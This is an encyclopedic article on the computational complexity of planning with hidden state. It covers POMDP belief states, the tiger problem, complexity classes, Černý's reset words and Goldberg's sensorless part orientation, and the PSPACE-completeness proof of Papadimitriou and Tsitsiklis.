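# The computational complexity of planning under partial observability and of acting without sensing

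## Planning with a hidden state, and how its difficulty is measured

Planning under partial observability is the problem of choosing actions without seeing the true state of the world. A robot faces this problem when it has a map of the building but does not know which corridor it is in. So does a mechanic deciding whether to dismantle a machine whose inner wear shows only in the quality of its output. In the extreme case, the planner has no sensors and needs one sequence of actions that works whatever the true state is.

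Computational complexity theory is the part of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, and most of its many results about planning with a hidden state are discouraging. In the worst case, planning is much harder when the state is hidden than when it is fully visible, and no algorithm can solve the general problem if the number of steps is unlimited. Military writers call a commander's uncertainty about the enemy's situation and his own the "fog of war", and people still dispute whether these theorems limit how far any planner, however intelligent, could see through it. The answer depends on the details of the model and on the technical meaning of "hard".

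### The model

The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, a paper that brought operations-research work on the model to readers in artificial intelligence, define it by six items:

- a finite set S of states of the world;
- a finite set A of actions;
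- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s;
- a finite set Ω of observations;
- an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability that the planner observes o after action a has led to state s′.

If the last two items are removed and the planner sees the state directly, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every history of observations. The planner wants the policy with the highest expected total reward over its horizon, the number of steps for which it acts. If the horizon is infinite, the reward t steps after the first is usually multiplied by γ^t, where γ is smaller than 1, so that the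 sum stays finite.

Any action can both change the state and provide information, so the model has no separate category of sensing actions. Stopping to ask for directions takes time but gives the robot information, and so does driving into a dead end and crashing. An optimal policy accounts for both effects of every action. The planner also knows all the probabilities in advance, including those governing how the state changes, so only the current state is hidden, as Monahan (1982) points out in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. In most real situations a planner would know less, but the hardness results hold even under this assumption.

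Monahan traces the subject back to work by Shiryaev and Dynkin on controlling random processes with incomplete information, and credits Drake with the first explicit POMDP. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) introduced the reformulation on which most later work rests, in which the planner's knowledge replaces the hidden state. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) then derived the shape of the optimal solution for finite horizons and gave an algorithm to compute it, with machine maintenance as the example. Complexity results in the following decades showed that computational difficulties remained, although Monahan had written that Sondik was the first to "address and resolve" them.

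### Belief states

A planner that reacts only to its latest observation does badly, because it must then do the same thing in every place that looks the same. It needs memory. Storing the whole history would do, but the history grows with every step, and there is a tidier summary. The belief state b assigns to each state s the probability b(s) that the world is in s, given everything the planner has done and observed. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

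b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × [ Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ] / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum in the square brackets is the probability, under the old belief, that the action leads to s′. The factor O(s′, a, o) weights this by the probability of observing o after action a leads to s′. The denominator is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, which the planner recognises when it stands there; the other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a planner that runs into the end of the corridor stays put. At first the planner gives probability 1/3 to each of squares 1, 2 and 4. It then moves east and does not see the goal. The move alone would give probability 0.067 to square 1, 0.30 to each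 of squares 2 and 4, and 0.333 to the goal. Not seeing the goal rules out square 3, and rescaling the rest gives 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for squares 1, 2 and 4. After another move east, again without seeing the goal, these probabilities are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the planner has learned that it is probably in square 4 even though it has never seen the goal.

The belief state is a sufficient statistic: once the planner has it, no further detail of the past would improve its estimate of the present state or its expected reward. The planner can therefore treat each belief as a state, an idea that goes back to Åström. The actions stay the same, the reward for an action is its average over the belief, Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), and the probability of moving from one belief to another follows from the probabilities of the observations. The result is a fully observable MDP, since the planner always knows its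 own belief, and an optimal policy for it is optimal for the original problem. Rhenius (1974), in *Incomplete Information in Markovian Decision Models*, extended the transformation to much more general sets of states.

The difficulty moves into the size of the new problem. Two hidden states give a continuum of beliefs, one for each probability from 0 to 1 of being in the first state. If the planner has no probabilities and tracks only which states are still possible, the number of beliefs is finite, but 20 states already allow 2²⁰ − 1 of them, a little over a million.

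### The tiger problem

The best-known small POMDP also comes from Kaelbling and colleagues. A tiger is behind one of two closed doors and a reward is behind the other. The planner can open either door or listen. Opening the door with the reward adds 10 to the planner's score, opening the tiger's door subtracts 100, and listening subtracts 1. When the planner listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. After a door is opened, the tiger is placed behind a random door and the game starts again.

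Let p be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100. With no information, p is 0.5 and the expected reward is −45, so listening, with a reward of −1, is far better. If the planner listens once and hears the tiger on the left, p rises to 0.85. A planner that acted on the most likely state would now open the right-hand door, for an expected reward of −6.5. A second sound from the left raises p to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), about 0.97, and the expected reward to about +6.7. If the second sound comes from the right instead, the two sounds cancel and p returns to 0.5.

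If the planner has only one action left, it should open a door when its belief p that the tiger is behind the other door exceeds 0.90, the point at which the expected reward for opening, 110p − 100, rises above the −1 for listening. With two actions left, it should never open a door first, however sure it is, because the tiger would then move and the planner would have to take its last action without knowing where the tiger is. For the long run, the computed optimal policy is to keep listening until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other, then open the opposite door. By simple arithmetic, this takes about 2.7 listens per round and earns about 4 net, whereas guessing loses 45 on average.

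The puzzle is easy because many different histories lead to the same belief. Ten listens can produce 1,024 different sequences of sounds, but only the difference between the number of lefts and rights affects the belief, and that difference takes just 11 values. Planning problems in general do not simplify this way. Even in this puzzle, the policy depends on the sensor's accuracy. Kaelbling and colleagues find that when listening is right only 65% of the time, the planner must wait until it has heard one side five more times than the other. They add that nobody can bound the memory an optimal policy needs from the size of the problem alone.

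### Counting policies

A policy for a fixed number of steps is a tree. The root is the first action, and each possible observation leads along its own branch to a next action, which branches in the same way until the steps run out. According to the textbook chapter *Exact Belief State Planning* (2022), a tree for h steps with |Ω| possible observations has (|Ω|ʰ − 1) / (|Ω| − 1) decision points. Any of the |A| actions can be chosen at each one, so the number of policies is |A| raised to the number of decision points.

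The tiger problem has 3 actions and 2 observations. A two-step policy has 3 decision points, so there are 3³ = 27 possible policies. With five steps, there are 31 decision points and 3³¹ policies, about 6 × 10¹⁴. With ten steps, there are 1,023 decision points, and the number of policies has 489 digits.

Exact algorithms save work by discarding useless trees, which are the majority. The value of a fixed tree is a linear function of the belief, like 110p − 100 above. The best achievable value is the upper edge of all these lines, which is a convex curve made of straight pieces, as Smallwood and Sondik proved for every finite horizon. An algorithm can discard any tree whose line never reaches the upper edge, along with every longer tree that contains it. In the tiger problem, five of the 27 two-step trees remain. In larger problems too many remain, and Kaelbling and colleagues reported that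 the algorithm they introduced in 1998 became impractical somewhere above 15 states and 15 observations.

The number of policies, 6 × 10¹⁴ for the five-step tiger problem, does not explain why planning with a hidden state is hard. A fully observed problem with 10 states, 3 actions and 5 steps has many more, 3⁵⁰ or about 7 × 10²³, yet a computer can find the best one with at most 1,500 multiplications. It works backwards from the last step and records the best action for each state at each step. This works because the best action in a state does not depend on how the planner got there. A huge number of policies makes it impractical to try them one by one, but showing that every method is slow takes a different kind of argument.

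### Complexity classes

Complexity theorists work with yes-or-no questions. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues turn planning into such a question by asking whether a given POMDP has a policy whose expected reward over a given horizon is at least some number K. Finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering this question, because once we know the best policy's value, we can compare it with K.

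A problem here is the infinite collection of all such questions, and each question is an instance. A problem's difficulty is measured by how the time or memory needed to solve it grows with the length n of the instance, taking the worst instance of each length. Growth like n² or n³ is polynomial. A complexity class is the set of problems that a computer can solve within a given limit on time or memory.

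| Class | Limit | Larger than P? |
|---|---|---|
| P | polynomial time | |
| NP | polynomial time to check a proposed solution | probably; no proof |
| PSPACE | polynomial memory, any amount of time | probably; no proof |
| EXP | exponential time, of the order of 2ⁿ | yes; proof exists |
| EXPSPACE | exponential memory | yes; proof exists |
| 2-EXP | doubly exponential time, 2 to the power 2ⁿ | yes; proof exists |

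The exponent n may also be a fixed power of n. For n = 20, n³ is 8,000, 2ⁿ is about a million, and two to the power of 2ⁿ has more than 315,000 digits.

Each class contains the ones above it in the table. A computation that runs for polynomial time can use only a polynomial amount of memory, so P lies inside PSPACE. A machine with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible contents, and once it repeats one it loops forever, so PSPACE lies inside EXP. Theorists have proved that P and EXP differ, so at least one class in the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXP must be strictly larger than the one before, but nobody knows which. In the conference tutorial *Computational Complexity of Automated Planning and Scheduling*, Rintanen (2016) therefore calls problems at the level of NP and PSPACE "presumably intractable" and those at EXP and above "provably intractable". A proof that a planning problem is at the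 level of EXPSPACE rules out fast algorithms without any assumption, whereas a proof that it is at the level of PSPACE does so only if P and PSPACE differ, which nearly all specialists expect but nobody has proved.

Theorists compare problems using reductions, which are fast procedures that turn any instance of problem X into an instance of problem Y with the same answer. Rintanen's example reduces map colouring to logical satisfiability. Map colouring is the problem of deciding whether each region of a map can be given one of three colours so that neighbours always differ. The reduction creates one logical clause for each region ("red or green or blue") and three for each pair of neighbours ("not both red", and likewise for green and blue). The map can be coloured exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies all the clauses. Any fast method for satisfiability would therefore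 give a fast method for colouring, so if colouring is hard, satisfiability is too.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. The standard way to prove hardness is to encode the run of a computer as an instance of the problem. Rintanen's tutorial gives the full construction for classical planning, where the planner knows the starting state and the effects of its actions are certain. State variables record the contents of each memory cell of an abstract computer with polynomial memory, along with its position in memory and its internal state, and each action performs one step of the computation. A plan that reaches the goal exists exactly when the computer ends by answering yes. Every problem that can be solved with polynomial memory therefore reduces to classical planning, so classical planning is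 PSPACE-hard.

Undecidable problems lie beyond all these classes. No algorithm can solve every instance of such a problem correctly, however much time and memory it has. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Undecidability requires something unbounded, such as a number that can grow forever or a history with no last step. Planning for a POMDP with a fixed number of steps is always decidable, since a computer could in principle try every policy tree.

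### What worst-case hardness leaves open

All of these results describe the worst case. A proof that a problem is PSPACE-complete shows that, if P and PSPACE differ, no fast method solves *every* instance. It doesn't show how many instances are hard, or whether the hard ones resemble problems people want to solve. The tiger problem is an instance of a hard problem, yet its solution fits in one sentence. These theorems describe how the required computation grows with the size of the instance, so they can't show that any single instance is hard. For one fixed yes-or-no question, a program could just print the correct answer.

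Rintanen observes that many NP-complete problems can be solved by good guessing, and schedulers routinely find good solutions to very large ones. He is less hopeful about PSPACE, where a polynomial number of guesses is not enough. He stresses that the practical gap between the two classes is large, even though the best known algorithms for both take exponential time in theory.

Rintanen argues that choosing one action at a time, with a new observation before each choice, is no easier in the worst case than computing a whole policy, because a first action with a given guarantee exists exactly when a complete plan with that guarantee exists. The argument depends on the guarantee staying the same. A planner that accepts a weaker guarantee is solving a different problem, which may well be easier.

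### Explicit and compact encodings

Complexity theorists measure effort relative to the length of the instance, so the way the instance is written down matters. Suppose a planner has nine toy blocks on a table and moves one block at a time from one stack to another. The blocks can be arranged in 4,596,553 ways. An explicit encoding lists every arrangement and every move between them. A compact encoding uses variables such as "A is on B" and describes the moves with rules such as "take A off B and put it on C", with one rule for each choice of blocks. It needs only 648 rules to generate all the arrangements.

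A simple search through all the arrangements takes the same time whether the input is an explicit list or a set of rules. That time is roughly proportional to the length of the list but exponential in the length of the rules. Accordingly, classical planning is well inside P when the input is an explicit graph and PSPACE-complete when the input is a set of such rules. With rule schemas, which leave the names of the objects blank and can stand for exponentially many single rules, it rises to EXPSPACE or beyond. Rintanen calculates the amount of computation for a very large graph and finds that it is the same in all three cases.

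A problem with a short description often has regularities that a clever algorithm could use. But Rintanen reports that, for a large number of graph problems, theorists have proved that a short description does not reduce the computation needed in the worst case.

With a hidden state, the choice of encoding matters even more. Boutilier and Poole (1996) point out in *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes* that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, which makes it hard even to write the problem down state by state. Twenty yes-or-no variables give about a million states, and the transition table for a single action then has about 10¹² entries. Kaelbling and colleagues considered the need to list every state a weakness of their own method, but in 1998 they saw no evidence yet that algorithms for compact descriptions planned significantly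 faster.

A complexity result for planning is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which encoding it assumes. The 1987 theorem that planning over a fixed number of steps with a hidden state is PSPACE-complete assumes explicit tables. Bernstein and colleagues compare this result with the one for a visible state, where the problem is in P. The complexity is higher for compactly stated problems: EXPSPACE for conformant planning, in which one fixed sequence of actions must reach the goal from every possible starting state without any observations, and 2-EXP for contingent planning, in which the plan may branch on observations.

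## 1964–1993: resetting machines and orienting parts without sensors

A planner without sensors can still become certain of the state if some of its actions lead from different states to the same one. Goldberg (1993), in *Orienting Polygonal Parts without Sensors*, gives the example of a robot somewhere in an empty square room. If the robot drives north for long enough to reach a wall, and then west for long enough to reach another, it ends up in the north-west corner without needing to know where it started.

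Resetting a machine or orienting a part without sensors is a simple form of conformant planning, in which every action is deterministic and only the starting state is unknown. The planner knows the current state once only one remains possible. Automata theorists studied this problem from the 1950s on, and roboticists rediscovered it in the 1980s.

### Černý's four-state machine

A finite automaton is a list of states with a table that gives the next state for each state and action. A reset word is a fixed sequence of actions that brings the automaton to the same known state, whatever state it started in. Jan Černý introduced the notion explicitly in 1964. *Synchronizing Automata and the Černý Conjecture* (Volkov, 2008) traces it to Moore's 1956 thought experiments about devices in an unknown state. Moore's experimenter chose each action based on the outputs so far. In 1958, Ginsburg fixed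 the sequence in advance and used the outputs only to work out the final state, whereas Černý used no outputs at all.

His four-state machine has states 0, 1, 2 and 3, arranged in a circle. Action a moves every state one place round the circle, so 3 goes to 0. Action b moves state 3 to state 0 and leaves the other three where they are. (Volkov's diagram swaps the letters and numbers the states differently.) The sequence b aaa b aaa b resets the machine in nine steps:

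| Actions | States still possible afterwards |
|---|---|
| none | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| b | 0, 1, 2 |
| aaa | 3, 0, 1 |
| b | 0, 1 |
| aaa | 3, 0 |
| b | 0 |

Action a never shrinks the set of possible states, because it only turns the set. Action b shrinks the set only when 3 and 0 are both possible, and the turns between uses of b bring that about.

No shorter sequence works. We can check this by drawing a graph of the 15 non-empty sets of states, with arrows for the two actions, and finding the shortest route from the full set to a set with one member. A planner that always takes the quickest way to eliminate one more state does worse, taking ten steps. After the first b, it turns the machine only twice, because b then merges 3 with 0. That leaves 0 and 2, on opposite sides of the circle, and merging them takes six more steps.

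### Finding a reset word, and finding the shortest

This map grows exponentially with the number of states n, so it is no use for large machines. Černý showed that it isn't needed to decide whether a reset word exists, because a machine has one exactly when, for every pair of states, some sequence of actions merges the two. A reset word merges every pair, so the condition is necessary. It is also sufficient, because the planner can take any two states that are still possible and apply a sequence that merges them. An action with a certain effect can't turn one possible state into two, so the set of possible states shrinks by at least one. Repeating this leaves a single state after at most n − 1 rounds.

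The computer therefore only has to examine pairs. Twenty states form about a million possible sets but only 190 pairs. According to Volkov, the check takes time proportional to n² times the number of actions, and the best known method for writing out a reset word takes time on the order of n³ when the number of actions is fixed, so both run in polynomial time.

The resulting word may be longer than necessary, and finding the shortest one is much harder. Volkov credits Eppstein (1990) with the proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a machine has a reset word of a given length. The proof is a reduction from satisfiability. A simple version starts with a logical formula with v variables, made up of clauses that must all be true. The machine has a row of v + 1 states for each clause, plus one final state that no action leaves. Its two actions are "true" and "false". In the j-th state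 of a row, an action leads to the final state if giving that value to variable j satisfies the clause, and to the next state in the row otherwise. From the last state of a row, both actions lead to the final state.

A machine that starts at the beginning of a row reaches the final state within v steps only if the chosen values satisfy that row's clause. A machine that starts further along the row gets there within v steps whatever actions the planner chooses. So a reset word of length v exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula. Any sequence of v + 1 actions resets this machine, so the hard part is deciding whether v actions are enough.

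Volkov reports Berlinkov's result that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a reset word within any fixed multiple of the shortest length. Planning without observations is also NP-complete when the system is governed by chance and the plan runs for a fixed number of steps.

### How long reset words can get

Černý extended the four-state machine to every number of states n, and the shortest reset word of the n-state version has (n − 1)² steps. He later conjectured that every n-state machine with a reset word has one of at most (n − 1)² steps. The conjecture is still open. The best proven bound is about 0.1654n³, according to the survey *Synchronizing Automata* (Szykuła, August 2026). For 100 states, the conjectured bound is 9,801 steps and the proven bound is roughly 165,000. *List of Results on the Černý Conjecture and Reset Thresholds* (Volkov, 2025) reports that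 nobody has proved any bound proportional to n². Volkov also records that Trahtman, who posted several claimed proofs, wrote to him in February 2024 that he had found an error in the latest.

One approach to the conjecture works backwards from a single target state, repeatedly enlarging the set of states from which the remaining actions lead to the target. If every enlargement takes at most n steps, the total is at most (n − 1)², and mathematicians have proved the conjecture this way for some classes of machine. *Certificates for short extending words in a finite automaton* (2026) shows that the limit of n steps cannot in general be lowered to n − 1, because Černý's four-state machine could then be reset in seven steps, and it needs nine.

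The gap between n² and n³ matters little for the complexity of planning, since both are polynomial. Černý's machines are also far from typical. Chapuy and Perarnau proved in *Short Synchronizing Words for Random Automata* (2025) that a random machine with two actions almost always has a reset word of length at most on the order of √n log n. Szykuła's experiments with up to 10,000 states suggest that the typical length grows more slowly, like √n.

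### When only some states are possible

Now suppose the planner also knows at the start that the state belongs to a given subset. This extra knowledge doesn't necessarily make the problem easier. If the machine has a reset word, the same word still works. A machine without one may still have a sequence that merges the states in the subset, but Rystsov showed in 1983 that deciding whether it does is PSPACE-complete.

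The argument with pairs fails for the subset. Even if each pair in it can be merged, the actions that merge one pair can move a third state to one that can never be merged with the result.

Szykuła identifies the problem behind the hardness proof as deciding whether any given number of automata all accept some common input. This becomes a question about merging if we treat the automata as one large machine and add two states, "yes" and "no", that no action leaves. A new action, "stop", sends every accepting state to "yes" and every other state of the automata to "no". The subset to merge consists of the automata's starting states and "yes". Since no action leaves "yes", the planner can merge the subset only by using "stop" when all the automata are in accepting states.

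The required sequences can be very long. Suppose a machine has seven cycles of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 states, plus the two extra states, for a total of 60. Each cycle has one accepting state and starts one place past it. The only actions are "stop" and a step that advances every cycle by one place. All seven cycles first reach their accepting states together after 510,509 steps, so the shortest merging sequence, which ends with "stop", has 510,510 actions. An older proven bound guarantees that any whole machine with n states and a reset word can be reset in at most (n³ − n)/6 steps, which is 35,990 for 60 states.

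Conformant planning usually resembles this second problem, because some but not all states are ruled out at the start. The results so far assume an explicit encoding. With a compact encoding, the complexity rises to EXPSPACE.

### Orienting parts

Factories have a practical version of the reset problem. Parts arrive in a jumble, and a machine has to turn them all the same way before assembly. The usual device is a vibrating bowl with a spiral track, where pins and cutouts knock wrongly turned parts back into the bowl. Goldberg writes that specialists design the tracks by trial and error, which can take several months for a new part shape, and that nobody can guarantee a working track exists.

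Volkov shows how close this is to Černý's machine with the example of a square part that has a bump on one side and lies on a conveyor belt in one of four orientations. A high obstacle beside the belt catches every part and turns it 90 degrees. A low obstacle turns a part by the same amount, but only if the bump points down. The high obstacle is action a and the low one is action b, so a row of nine obstacles (low, three high, low, three high, low) leaves every part with its bump to the left.

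Natarajan came to the reset problem in 1986 while studying the design of such feeders. He gave a polynomial-time method for finding a reset sequence from a list of possible operations, but he did not ask which operations a real device could perform on a real part. Erdmann and Mason started from the mechanics in their 1988 work on sensorless manipulation. They tilted a rectangular tray so that a part inside it slid against the sides. There are infinitely many tilt angles, but Goldberg explains that Erdmann and Mason's analysis of the part's shape sorted them into finitely many classes with the same effect. A computer could then search for a sequence of tilts that always leaves the part in the same orientation. The search finds such a sequence if one exists, but Erdmann and Mason had no bound on the sequence's length, and so none on the search time.

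### Goldberg's theorem

Goldberg replaced the tray with an ordinary gripper with two parallel jaws. Each action turns the gripper to a chosen angle, closes it as far as it will go, and opens it again. He proved that for every polygonal part, some fixed sequence of these actions orients the part up to symmetry, whatever its initial orientation.

The result holds only "up to symmetry" because a gripper turned by 180 degrees is the same gripper, so squeezing alone can't distinguish a part from the same part turned halfway round. The proof assumes that a flat, rigid part lies alone between the jaws, that everything moves slowly, that both jaws touch the part at the same moment, and that there is no friction between part and jaws. Only the part's outline matters, with any dents filled in.

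When the jaws close, the part rotates until one of its edges lies flat against a jaw, so a range of initial orientations ends in the same final orientation. For example, the first squeeze leaves a rectangle with sides in the ratio 3 to 2 either lengthwise or crosswise, two orientations that are 90 degrees apart. A single squeeze can collapse a range of about 113 degrees into one orientation. If the gripper turns by 45 degrees before the second squeeze, both possibilities fit inside that range, with about 11 degrees to spare on either side, and the rectangle ends in the same orientation either way.

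For other shapes the algorithm works backwards. It begins with the widest range of orientations that one squeeze collapses to a single angle. It then looks for a wider range that one squeeze narrows enough to fit inside the first, and continues in this way until the range covers a full period of the part's symmetry. The theorem holds because this search never gets stuck, and the proof is short. Let s(θ) be the orientation after a squeeze if the orientation before it was θ, both measured relative to the gripper. Let T be the period of symmetry, so that s(θ + T) = s(θ) + T, and let h be the width of the current range. Then

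∫₀ᵀ [ s(θ + h) − s(θ) − h ] dθ = 0.

Averaged over all positions, a range of width h still has width h after the squeeze. So either some range of that width comes out narrower, or every one keeps its width. In the first case the algorithm can continue, because s is a step function and the range can extend to the end of its last step without changing the result. The second case occurs only when h is a period of symmetry, and then the plan is complete.

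Goldberg proved that the plan for a part with n sides has at most on the order of n² squeezes and conjectured that the true bound is proportional to n. Chen and Ierardi proved the conjecture in *The complexity of oblivious plans for orienting and distinguishing polygonal parts*. Goldberg's program handled hundreds of shapes in well under a second each on an early-1990s workstation.

He also analysed a variant in which one jaw pushes the part before the other closes. This removes the 180-degree ambiguity and the need for simultaneous contact, but planning requires the part's centre of mass. Such plans for a four-sided part and a house-shaped part worked in almost all trials on real robots at two universities. Occasionally a part failed to settle against the pushing jaw, perhaps because the push was too short or the estimated centre of mass was inaccurate.

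### The structure that makes blind plans work

A squeeze can bring a part to the same final orientation from different starting ones. With rotations alone, different orientations would stay different, and no plan could orient the part without sensing. The gripper can also turn to any angle between squeezes, so the planner can choose each squeeze to narrow the remaining range of orientations. Černý's machine needs such long plans because it has only one kind of turn and one place where states merge.

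Planning stays tractable because squeezes and turns both preserve the circular order of the orientations: some may merge, but none overtakes another. The same is true of Černý's two actions. For machines with this property, the states from which the rest of a plan leads to the target always form an unbroken arc of the circle. A circle of n states has only (n − 1)² different arcs with two or more members, or 361 for 20 states. A shortest plan, followed backwards from its end, never visits the same arc twice, so it has at most (n − 1)² steps, which proves Černý's conjecture for this class. In *Reset Sequences for Finite Automata with Application to Design of Parts Orienters*, Eppstein (1987) showed how to find the shortest reset sequence for these machines in polynomial time, although the problem is NP-hard for machines in general.

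Most problems of moving by contact under uncertainty lack such structure, and many have no guaranteed plan. Goldberg cites a theorem by Canny and Reif that deciding whether a guaranteed plan exists is hard for nondeterministic exponential time, a class that contains EXP.

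## 1985–1987: planning over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete

Černý's machine and Goldberg's gripper respond predictably to each action, and their planners see nothing. In a POMDP, chance affects the outcomes, and the planner gets some information about the state as it acts. The computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou and the control theorist John Tsitsiklis studied how hard planning is in this setting, first in a 1985 report and then in a 1987 journal article, *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*. In the article, they proved that planning over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete when the planner sees only part of the state.

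Their model is encoded explicitly and differs slightly from the one in the opening section. Actions have costs instead of rewards, so the planner wants the lowest expected total. The sensors also make no random errors. The states are divided into groups, and the planner sees only which group the current state belongs to. This loses no generality, because any POMDP with random observations has an equivalent in which the state determines the observation, and the description grows only polynomially, according to Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. The problem's difficulty therefore does not come from sensor noise.

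### When the planner sees the state

A planner that sees the state can plan in polynomial time by working backwards from the last step. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that this problem is also P-complete, meaning that every problem in P can be reduced to it using very little memory. Theorists expect that adding processors cannot make P-complete problems much faster to solve, though nobody has proved this.

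The reduction is from the problem of deciding whether a logic circuit of AND and OR gates outputs true, given a fixed true or false value at each input. Each gate becomes a state, and the process begins at the output gate. At an OR gate, the planner chooses which of the gate's two inputs to move to. At an AND gate, the process moves to either input with equal probability. The process eventually reaches one of the circuit's inputs, and the planner receives a penalty of 1 if that input is false.

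The planner can achieve an expected cost of zero exactly when the circuit's output is true. At an OR gate it needs only one good branch, but at an AND gate both branches must be good, because either could be chosen at random. If every action has only one possible outcome, there are no AND gates, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that many parallel processors can solve that case very fast.

### Polynomial memory is enough

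When the state is hidden, the problem is to decide whether some policy has an expected cost of at most K over T steps, where T is at most polynomial in the size of the tables. The policy tree grows exponentially with T, so an algorithm can't write out a whole policy and check it in polynomial space.

The algorithm can instead search the tree of possible action and observation sequences. It follows one sequence to the end, backs up one step, tries the next possibility, and continues until it has covered the tree. Along the way it keeps a weight w(s) for each state s, which is the probability, given the actions so far, that the planner has seen the observations so far and the world is now in s. The weights follow the same update rule as the belief state, but without the division.

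Let c(s, a) be the cost of action a in state s, and let w_{a,o} be the new weights after action a and observation o. The lowest cost the planner can achieve with k steps left is then

V(w, k) = minₐ [ Σₛ w(s) c(s, a) + Σₒ V(w_{a,o}, k − 1) ],

with V(w, 0) = 0. The costs for different observations simply add up, because the weights already include the probability of each history. The algorithm can pick the best action separately after each history, since what the planner does after one history has no effect on what happens after another.

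For each step of the current sequence, the algorithm stores the action and observation it is trying, the weights, a running sum and the best total so far. Multiplying probabilities adds only a limited number of digits per step, so memory grows polynomially even though time grows exponentially. The algorithm never compares whole policies. In the ten-step tiger problem, it goes through 3¹⁰ × 2⁹ sequences, about 30 million, but stores data for only ten steps at a time.

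The argument carries over to quite different models. *Quantum POMDPs* (2014) applies it to a hidden quantum state, and *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) applies it to a planner whose reward depends on what an onlooker believes. The second model also requires that the reward can be computed in polynomial memory.

### Turning a formula into a planning problem

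Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis used quantified Boolean formulas to show that the problem is also PSPACE-hard. Such a formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, preceded by a "there is" or a "for all" for each variable, in a fixed order. Deciding whether the formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Lusena and colleagues describe it as a game in which one player sets the "there is" variables and an opponent sets the "for all" variables. The formula is true if the first player can make every clause true whatever the opponent does.

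In the planning problem, the planner takes the role of the first player, and chance replaces the opponent. The process first picks one of the m clauses uniformly at random, without revealing it to the planner. It then goes through the variables in order. The planner sets each "there is" variable to true or false, and a fair coin sets each "for all" variable. The planner sees every value, but the state also has a hidden part that records the chosen clause and whether any value so far has satisfied it. At the end, the planner receives a penalty of 1 if that clause is still unsatisfied.

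The observations don't depend on the clause, so the planner never learns which clause was picked. It can only set each variable based on the values it has already seen, as a strategy in the game does. If the strategy fails for even one combination of coin tosses, that combination leaves some clause unsatisfied, and there is a positive probability that those tosses occur and the process has picked that clause. A policy therefore has an expected cost of zero only if it wins the game every time, which is why random coin tosses can replace a hostile opponent.

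The formula "for all y there is an x with x equal to y" can be written as two clauses, "x or not y" and "y or not x". The coin sets y. If the planner sees the result, it can set x to match, which makes both clauses true and the cost 0. If the planner can't see y, then whatever it chooses for x, y differs from it with probability 1/2. In that case exactly one clause fails, and the process picks that clause with probability 1/2, so the expected cost is 1/4. For the reversed formula, "there is an x that equals y for all y", the expected cost is 1/4 even if the planner can see the coin, because it has to choose x before the coin falls.

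The construction works only because the clause is hidden from the planner. For example, the formula with clauses "x" and "not x" is contradictory, but a planner that knew which clause would be checked could set x to satisfy it and incur no penalty. Without that knowledge, its average penalty is 1/2. Since any clause might be the one checked, the planner can be sure of avoiding the penalty only by satisfying all of them at once.

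The resulting POMDP is small. It has six states for each pair of a clause and a variable, because the variable can be waiting for a value, just set to true or just set to false, and the clause can be already satisfied or not. Adding two final states for each clause and a single starting state gives 6mn + 2m + 1 states for n variables and m clauses. The process takes one step to pick the clause, two for each variable and one to incur any penalty, or 2n + 2 in total. (The article printed 2m + 2, which Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis corrected in a one-line *Erratum*.) The formula about x and y becomes a problem with 29 states and six steps. Since the horizon is always shorter than the number of states, the hardness doesn't depend on long plans.

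The 1987 hardness proof depends on requiring an exact answer. If the formula is false, the best policy may fail for only one combination of coin tosses and one clause. With 30 "for all" variables and 100 clauses, its expected cost could be less than one in 100 billion, and the reduction needs the planner to distinguish that cost from zero. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) points out that the theorem therefore shows hardness only for planners whose error is at most exponentially small. Later reductions extended the result to much larger errors.

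Deciding whether some plan is certain to succeed is PSPACE-complete, but deciding whether some plan has any chance of success is far easier. Suppose rewards are never negative, and we ask whether any policy has an expected reward above zero. One path to a reward is enough, because the planner can follow the actions on that path without observing anything and will succeed with some positive probability. Lusena and colleagues report that this problem is complete for NL, a class inside P that allows only a logarithmic amount of working memory.

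### Why planning without observations is easier

If the planner gets no observations, the problem drops from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete. A policy is then a list of T actions. To check a proposed list, a computer starts with the initial probabilities, updates them for each action in turn, and adds up the expected costs, which takes on the order of T × |S|² multiplications. The problem is in NP because its solutions are short and a computer can check them quickly.

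The hardness proof uses the same construction without the "for all" variables. The planner then sets every variable itself and already knows the values, so removing the observations changes nothing. The construction now encodes ordinary satisfiability. The proof is close to the one for shortest reset words, except that here the process picks a clause at random. An expected cost of zero again requires the actions to work for every clause.

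Finding the best plan is easier without sensors, but that plan may be worse. In the formula about x and y, the planner that couldn't see y incurred a penalty of 1/4, and the one that could see it incurred none. The drop to NP also depends on the limit on the number of steps. Rystsov's problem of merging a subset of a machine's states has no sensors, no randomness and no such limit, and it is PSPACE-complete. Its shortest solution can be too long to write out and check quickly.

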